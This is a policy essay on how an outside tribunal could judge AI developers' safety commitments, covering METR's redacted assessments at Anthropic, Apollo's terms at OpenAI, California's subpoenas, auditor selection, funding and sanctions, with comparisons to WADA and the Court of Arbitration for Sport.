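A confidentiality order would not protect weights from hackers, who can steal them even from an expert who obeys it. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March a thief stole a key to public AI models and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. In May attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but some confidential model outputs had been accessible by mistake.

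Testers should therefore go to the developer's premises, use its computers and take away only their results. They also need access to the software around the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that a better "harness" of such software could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. One drawback of testing there is that the developer could watch what the testers try and prepare its defence accordingly.

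On-site inspection can't keep an unpatched software flaw or a method for growing a pathogen secret, because people can remember the details. Very few people should see such material. Experts with a government security clearance could examine it, give the panel a full report and publish a summary. In the summary, they might disclose that the model broke into two widely used browsers, but not how.

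If some evidence stayed secret, the accuser would have to answer it without seeing it. British courts handle a similar problem in national security cases by appointing a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party, but normally can't discuss the evidence with that party. An AI tribunal could appoint one for the accuser. The tribunal could publish the details of a software flaw once the maker had fixed it, but probably never those of a pathogen.

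The panel should decide which protection each document gets, because a developer would be tempted to put everything in the most restricted class. METR's most sensitive class of company data includes internal incidents as well as training processes and release dates. That is sensible for an invited evaluator that has promised confidentiality, but the panel should ask whether an incident report would help a rival or an attacker, and publish it if it would only embarrass the company.

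### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

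An earlier review of Anthropic had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. They worked only from the company's internal report and expected future reviews to have different terms.

METR published two reports on November 5 that drew on much deeper access, and one of them concerned a possible crossing. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review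 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody could have made that criticism as precisely from the public document, which is a good argument for having someone other than the developer write the public summary.

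But readers could not check METR's work either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, so effectively no fixed categories limited what it could redact. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

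Anthropic told METR that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR's team did not fully agree about it.

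Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a rigorous investigator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some evidence will have to be redacted to protect intellectual property. The case for publishing is even stronger for an adjudicator, because the losing side needs to know why it lost and other developers need to know what the ruling requires of them.

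METR's work at Anthropic is valuable as investigation, but like a licensed auditor's opinion, it involves no accuser and binds no one. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the assessment. METR can report the effect of a redaction but can't reverse it. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true, although expelling METR after an unwelcome finding would badly damage Anthropic's credibility.

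A tribunal could improve on the redaction rule with little extra work. A judge who was not hearing the main case would read the redacted and unredacted versions of a report and rule on each disputed passage. Anthropic has already shown both versions to an outsider. In 2025 it gave METR both drafts of a risk report, and METR commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction choices.

OpenAI chose different terms for its own outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes its agreement with Apollo Research, which will place six people in the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish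 it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

The terms of such assessments have varied a lot within one year. The earliest terms in this table come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several companies.

| Assessment | What the developer could keep out | What the assessor could disclose about it |
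|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Any non-public information about itself; it could also withdraw partway | Redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
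| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refusals to confirm a statement limit its conclusions |

Apollo's rule on employees would be unacceptable in a tribunal. If an engineer testified that the company had skipped a promised test, the company could dispute the testimony but should not be able to keep it out of the ruling.

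### What California got with a subpoena

OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors on November 16, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. In the complaint, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, which described selected security incidents only in general terms. The state also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

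OpenAI responded publicly to the lawsuit by saying it had already published detailed reports. That doesn't answer the allegation about the subpoenas, because the state says it received mostly published material. OpenAI may have better answers, for instance that the requests were too broad or covered legal advice. It would have to give them to a judge if the state asked for an order to produce the records.

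If the allegation is accurate, the assessors OpenAI invited will see much more than a public official with legal powers did. OpenAI has offered them model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. The difference is understandable, because the assessors agreed to limits on what they publish, while the state was gathering evidence to use against the company. But a developer has not accepted outside judgement if it opens its files only to people who can't punish it.

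The lawsuit gives the state a stronger position than the subpoenas did. A judge can require OpenAI to produce unredacted records under a confidentiality order, and can penalise it for disobeying. California lets companies withhold trade secrets in court unless that would conceal fraud or cause injustice.

### When a developer refuses to answer

Under Article 3.2.5 of the 2021 Code, a doping panel may hold an athlete's refusal to answer questions against them, which lawyers call drawing an adverse inference. Applying this rule to AI developers would be fair in one respect, because a company in the United States has no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate itself, whereas an athlete might stay silent for fear of a criminal charge. But a developer can have an honest reason for refusing, such as protecting its training methods, while an athlete with nothing to hide seldom has such a good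 reason.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 developers are accused of skipping a promised test and 40 of them did skip it. Of those 40, 24 refuse to hand over their logs. So do 18 of the 60 innocent developers, because they fear a leak. A developer that refuses has a 57% chance of being guilty (24 in 42), which is too low to meet any sensible reading of the "comfortable satisfaction" standard. Now suppose the tribunal offers to inspect the logs on the developer's own premises, and the same 24 guilty developers refuse but only three innocent ones do. The chance that a refusing developer is guilty rises to 89% (24 in 27).

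The tribunal should offer secure inspection first, and penalize a developer for withholding evidence only if it refuses that offer. Even then, the tribunal should draw only a narrow inference. If a developer won't show its monitoring logs, the tribunal could infer that it was not monitoring its models as promised, but not that a model had crossed a threshold. A redacted document should count as a refusal only if the developer also won't let the tribunal's own expert read the missing passages.

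California law already lets a jury hold the wilful suppression of evidence against a party, but not the valid use of a legal privilege, such as the one that protects advice from a lawyer. An AI tribunal should keep the exception for privilege.

An adverse inference can settle whether there was a breach, but it can't establish how dangerous the model is. When a release is imminent, the better response to a refusal is to extend the hold until the developer lets the inspectors in.

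### How far each adjudicator could see

A developer judging itself can see everything and controls what the public learns. California's SB 53 lets it redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, but nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions.

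The access that the proposed FRONTIER Act gives licensed auditors should cover all three kinds of secret, if the auditors' own security is good enough. The bill would be stronger if someone other than the developer ruled on the redactions in the public copy of the auditors' report.

Regulators and courts have the most power to force a developer to open its files, and the best-developed rules for sealing evidence. A California judge must normally find an overriding interest before sealing a court record, and so must justify secrecy publicly. In the EU, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can ask for its source code, but its officials must protect trade secrets. Such powers can work slowly when a company resists, as the California subpoenas show.

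A separate tribunal would start with the least power to obtain evidence. An arbitration panel such as the Court of Arbitration for Sport has to ask a court to compel an unwilling witness. Security clearances are also national, so the US government would be very unlikely to let a panel with a Chinese member read the details of an unpatched flaw in American software, and the Chinese government would have the same objection to an American member. An international tribunal could see trade secrets and carry out inspections if governments required developers to allow both as a condition of selling models. For attack details, it would probably have to accept a sealed finding from a national testing institute, ideally confirmed by another country's institute.

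Defenders and skeptics of today's redactions disagree about two testable questions. The first is whether the hidden material would help rivals. An independent panel could read the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment and report how many a competitor could use. The second is whether a trusted reader's summary is good enough. Another cleared team could study the same evidence without knowing METR's conclusions. If it agreed that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, the public could put more trust in such summaries. If it disagreed, a tribunal would need at least two independent readers for any evidence it kept secret.

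Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence. The most useful offer Anthropic could make is to let someone else decide what it may redact.

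## Who pays the judge, who picks the judge, and who can walk away

METR works inside Anthropic on terms that Anthropic can change. A tribunal created by law would have stronger rights to evidence, but it would still need money, members and some power over the companies it judged. Sport has had trouble with each of these. The United States has stopped paying its share of WADA's costs, promoters have organized a competition for athletes who take banned drugs, and sports authorities found it hard to exclude Russia even after its officials had corrupted the testing system.

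### A government that stops paying

Governments and the Olympic movement each provide half of WADA's budget. *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile A Minute, 2026) reports that Benin and Botswana owed $1,365 each for 2026, while the United States owed almost $4 million. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so a government's unpaid bill can cost WADA twice the amount owed. Ordway argues in *The US has exposed the World Anti-Doping Agency's precarious funding model* (2025) that this arrangement puts "a fox guarding the henhouse", because WADA depends on money from the bodies it oversees.

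The US government has withheld its dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) since 2024, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and owed $11.4 million by November 2026. According to KSL's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding*, the first Trump administration was unhappy with WADA's handling of the Russian doping scandal and had already considered making payment depend on reforms. WADA's decision not to appeal in the case of the 23 Chinese swimmers then united both parties in Congress against the agency.

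In February 2026 Congress set aside $3.7 million for WADA but barred payment until outside auditors confirmed that its governing bodies were doing their duty. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, listed the audits the agency already undergoes and replied that "the contribution is not conditional", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

WADA has some leverage of its own. The United States lost its seat on the executive committee in January 2025 because countries that don't pay can't sit on WADA's main decision-making bodies. In March 2026 the committee considered a rule that could also bar officials of non-paying governments from major sports events. Pells (2026), in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials*, points out that the draft had no exception for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, although WADA said the rule would not apply to those Games. The committee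 put off the decision. American athletes can compete whether or not the United States pays, as Tygart noted when he supported withholding the money.

The missing US payment equals nearly 8% of WADA's 2026 budget, or about 15% if the agency also loses the matching Olympic money. In February Bańka called WADA "financially very stable". By November WADA had cut some research funding, and its risk and audit committee considered finances the agency's biggest risk, according to Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*. The board still approved an 8.5% budget increase for 2027, and WADA has not agreed to the audit.

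So the United States has damaged WADA's research without getting what it asked for. It can fairly say that it had few other ways to hold the agency to account, but a government could use the same tactic to punish a sound ruling against its own athletes. Governments can also gain influence by giving more. WADA has accepted nearly $2.6 million in extra contributions from China, Egypt, India and Saudi Arabia for research and investigations, and the IOC promised to match them. Cottier found no sign that WADA favoured China in the swimmers' case, but an agency that takes gifts from governments whose athletes it polices will always be asked whether it favours the donors.

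The withheld dues do not directly weaken CAS, which gets its money from sports bodies and case fees. A system for judging AI developers should likewise fund its tribunal separately from whoever investigates and brings cases.

Each developer's share would be small. If a dozen developers evenly split a budget the size of the World Anti-Doping Agency's, each would pay about $4.7 million a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. The law should make the payment compulsory, fix it for several years at a time and have the tax authorities collect it, so that a developer could not withhold it during a dispute. It should also require regular public audits of the tribunal, so that nobody has to withhold money to force an audit.

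Ordinary courts already meet most of these conditions, and the US Constitution bars Congress from cutting a federal judge's pay. Government testing institutes are more exposed to political pressure, because politicians can cut their budgets every year. Researchers could test whether funders were influencing an AI tribunal, or the body that brings its cases, by checking whether budgets fell after unpopular rulings and whether investigators opened fewer cases against the companies that paid the most.

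### Choosing your own examiner

An athlete has no say in who analyses a sample. Under Article 6.1 of the World Anti-Doping Code, the anti-doping organization chooses the laboratory, and it also pays for the analysis. WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025), which sets out how WADA polices the organizations that apply the Code, classifies prompt payment of laboratories as a "Critical" requirement, the most serious kind. A laboratory therefore doesn't lose a customer by reporting that a famous athlete doped, unless the organization itself doesn't want to find doping. In Moscow, the state controlled the laboratory and also wanted its athletes to win medals.

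WADA is trying to reduce that danger at major events. A working group recommended that the host country's agency no longer plan the tests or choose the athletes, according to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026). In November, WADA's board approved restrictions of this kind for future Olympic and Paralympic Games.

Most proposals for licensed AI auditors let the audited company choose its auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its own IVO. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this is a basic flaw, because a strict IVO may lose clients to a more lenient one.

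Credit ratings are the usual cautionary example. Lashinsky (2007) explained during the mortgage crisis that a company that wanted to sell bonds paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them, and the agency collected its fee only if the sale went through. Sellers could also show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, blamed much of the ratings' failure on this "rating shopping" and on the agencies' conflict of interest, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*.

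Coffee (2011) wrote in *Ratings Reform* that few disinterested observers doubt that inflated ratings helped worsen the 2008 financial crisis. He also blamed the rating agencies' lack of competitors and their near immunity from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs similar immunity in most cases.

Shopping around for an auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model's safeguards are inadequate, and each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving them. A developer that must accept the auditor it is assigned has that same chance of approval, but if it can privately consult four and hire the most favourable, its chance rises to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), assuming the auditors' errors are independent.

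The problem continued after the 2008 crisis. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state insurance regulators, published research showing that private credit ratings, which are not available to the public, averaged 2.74 notches higher than public ones, according to the Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+. The figure should be treated with some caution because the NAIC retracted the paper after protests from private capital groups and newer rating agencies. The NAIC also proposed letting its staff overrule ratings they considered unreasonable, but insurers and members of Congress objected, according to *An NAIC plan to second-guess bond ratings is 'nonsensical', insurers say*. Regulators evidently find it hard to take back control once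 an industry is used to choosing its examiners.

The threat of losing their licences will deter auditors from being lenient only if the government can detect leniency without waiting for a catastrophe. The government could have a second team repeat a random sample of audits. It could also collect all developers' fees in a common fund and assign qualified auditors by lot.

Good evidence supports this combination. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested it in the Indian state of Gujarat on factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors often reported that a factory was just within the legal limit when it was not. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors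 were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's hacking ability. But when Illinois begins its compulsory audits in 2028, regulators could run a similar trial by letting half the developers choose their auditors, assigning auditors to the rest, and having one independent team recheck both groups. With only a dozen or so developers, they would have to repeat the trial over several years to learn much.

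The choice of judges also needs care. When WADA brings a case against an organization, each side nominates one arbitrator, and those two choose the chair from a special list drawn up by CAS. In *WADA v. RUSADA* (2020), a case against Russia's anti-doping agency, the CAS panel held that CAS did not have to disclose how it compiles that list. Such secrecy may be lawful, but an AI tribunal could avoid suspicion about how its judges are chosen by publishing its criteria, appointing judges for a single long term and assigning cases by lot, as many courts do.

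### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would replace the IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. An auditor that approves a dangerous model loses at most its fees and licence, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a reason to examine the developer's safeguards carefully and charge more if they are weak.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, describes how this works in car insurance. Insurers compete for customers by lowering premiums, and the most direct way to do that is to reduce accidents. After selling a policy, they save money by monitoring customers, for example with devices that record their driving. An AI insurer could similarly require access to a developer's test records.

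CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is much less optimistic, because insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly put a price on poor security and did little to improve it. The article deals mainly with businesses that use AI, and a law could give insurers much better access to the few companies that develop it. But insurers would then need the same scarce experts as the IVOs.

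A harder problem is that the possible losses could far exceed the insurance cover. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model could cause $100 billion in damage, the insurer would bear only 1% of the worst loss. It would therefore have little reason to spend more to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

Two proposals aim to raise more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but they would lose some or all of their investment if a defined disaster occurred. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory state scheme that charges each developer according to its risk, which would let the government influence developers without going through insurers. Trout concedes that not even a government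 could pay for an existential catastrophe.

Insurance would therefore be useful alongside an adjudicator but could not replace one. An insurer can raise a developer's premium if it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, but a rich developer might just pay it. An insurer would also have little reason to care about a broken promise that it considered harmless. The best evidence for the proposal would be that careless developers paid much higher premiums than careful ones and then improved. If every developer paid about the same, the insurers would not be adding much information.

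### Leaving by rewriting the rules

The organizers of the Enhanced Games, scheduled for May 24, 2026, tried to build a competition outside the World Anti-Doping Code. They allowed athletes to use some performance-enhancing drugs and offered $250,000 for winning an event, with possible bonuses of $1 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Analyzing Doping, Enhanced Sport, and Enterprise Responsibility*. The backers had ties to the investor Peter Thiel and to Donald Trump Jr.

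WADA called the event dangerous and irresponsible, but World Aquatics, which governs international swimming, did more to discourage athletes from joining. In 2025 it adopted a rule that excludes anyone who takes part in such an event or supports it. The organizers sued World Aquatics, WADA and USA Swimming for up to $800 million, and a federal judge in New York dismissed the case that November. No Olympic sport seems to have left the Code to join the organizers. An individual athlete can leave for the prize money, but a swimmer who does so risks never competing at the Olympics again, so the offer probably appeals most to those near the end of their careers.

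An AI developer can escape a promise much more easily by changing its own safety framework. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause training. It argued that if a careful company stopped while its rivals continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still expects to delay development in some circumstances, such as if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

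The argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that five others are creating. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the commitment, and it dropped the commitment when competition became intense. Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft of the new policy, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. An outside judge would have the same difficulty, because a promise to weigh the risks is much harder to rule on than a promise to stop.

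OpenAI also has a way out, because one clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival releases an equally dangerous model, though not to the rival's level. This is like letting the Canadian rower take steroids after a competitor did, as long as the rower took a smaller dose. Anti-doping rules do not allow this defence, because they apply to the competitor too.

Common rules would remove most of the justification for such clauses. At present, the developer that would benefit from the exception decides whether it applies. Until common rules exist, a developer that wants to use the exception should have to convince an adjudicator that the rival's model is as dangerous and lacks the safeguards.

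California could also require developers to give notice before they rewrite a framework. If a weaker promise took effect only six months after publication, a company could not use it to release a model that was nearly ready.

A statute or treaty is least vulnerable to this pressure, because a developer can't repeal it. The developer could still leave the market, or threaten to, but few companies would readily give up all their customers in California or the European Union. Researchers could test whether commercial pressure leads to weak promises by comparing the dates of framework revisions with the dates of model releases. If developers usually weakened a commitment shortly before a model would have triggered it, compulsory rules would be much easier to justify.

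### A member too important to lose

Even if a developer can't leave, the judge may not dare to expel it. The World Anti-Doping Agency faces this problem with large sporting nations, and tries to solve it by setting penalties in advance in its compliance standard.

If an organization doesn't correct a failure by the deadline and disputes WADA's formal notice, CAS decides the case. WADA has to prove non-compliance only on a balance of probabilities, a lower standard than it has to meet against an athlete. Lack of intent is no excuse. CAS should normally rule within three months of appointing its panel, and it can order temporary measures while the case continues. An organization that corrects the problem before CAS rules can usually avoid most of the penalties, but has to pay the costs and make up for any harm it caused.

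The penalties increase if the failure continues. For a national anti-doping agency that breaks a Critical requirement, the starting points are:

| Time without correction | What may happen in sport | A possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A fine, outside supervision or takeover of testing, and exclusion of the country's officials from events | A fine, and outsiders in charge of safety testing |
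| After 12 months | A further fine, and exclusion of the country's athletes, flag and anthem, with possible exceptions for neutral athletes | A ban on releasing new models unless outsiders clear them |
| After 24 months | The Olympic movement suspends its recognition | Loss of the right to sell models |

An AI tribunal would have to shorten these periods to weeks or months.

Russia was the largest test of the system. WADA needed the Moscow laboratory's database to prosecute athletes (WADA, 2021). Someone had altered it, so WADA sought four years of sanctions. Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, disputed the sanctions, and in December 2020 CAS found against RUSADA but cut the period to two years. The panel cited proportionality and the need to "encourage the next generation of Russian athletes", Firstpost reported. Critics called the decision a blow to clean athletes.

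According to SwimSwam's *CAS Upholds Ban On Russia, But Shortens It To Two Years*, WADA said it was disappointed but was "not the judge but the prosecutor". A separate court is supposed to work this way, since a judge that always gave the prosecutor what it asked for would be a weak check. The sanctions covered two Olympics, and WADA described them as the strongest ever imposed on a country for doping.

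But the sanctions changed less than the word "ban" suggests. Russian athletes competed at the Tokyo Olympics under the initials of the Russian Olympic Committee and won 71 medals. Kamila Valieva gave her positive sample in December 2021, while the sanctions were still in force. One case can't prove that the sanctions failed, but it suggests that removing a flag doesn't by itself reform the people around an athlete. CAS had good reason not to punish athletes for what officials did. It would have been more useful to focus on who ran the testing.

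Pressure over Russia continues on a separate issue. Lund and Grohmann (2026) report in *IOC defends Russian Olympic Committee reinstatement* that in July 2026 the IOC had to defend its provisional decision to lift the Russian Olympic Committee's suspension after nine EU countries called for funding cuts. A body that judges a powerful member can expect complaints whichever way it rules.

Excluding an AI developer would be harder than excluding Russia from the Olympics. About two hundred countries send teams, so the Games can continue without one. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and fewer build the most capable models. Suspending one could cut off businesses and hospitals that had done nothing wrong, and its government might object that the suspension was helping a foreign rival.

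Fines avoid that problem, but most are too small. Even for a company with revenue of $5 billion a year, which is well below what the leading ones earn, the maximum penalties look like this:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $5 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million for one violation | Less than two hours |
| Illinois | $3 million for a later violation | About five hours |
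| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $30 million for one violation lasting 30 days | About two days |
| EU AI Act | $150 million, or 3% of annual turnover | About 11 days |

If an early release would bring this company an extra $50 million, it could pay California's penalty for a single violation and still make a large profit, even if it knew it would be caught. Repeated violations would raise the total, and the damage to its reputation might matter more than the fine. Still, only the EU's penalty is clearly large enough to change its decision, because that penalty grows with the company.

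A sanction is most credible if a judge could impose it without disrupting anyone who already relies on the developer. One such sanction would be to put outsiders in charge of the developer's safety testing and hold its next release. Customers would keep their current service, but the developer would lose what it had hoped to gain by skipping the safeguards. Courts could order something similar, but a private tribunal would need a government to enforce its order.

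The rulebook should set out these steps before anyone knows which company will face them. Otherwise each case would become a negotiation in which the largest developer had the strongest position. Similar breaches by a leading company and a minor one would test the tribunal. If it delayed the minor company's next model but only fined the leader, that would show it considered the leader too important to judge.
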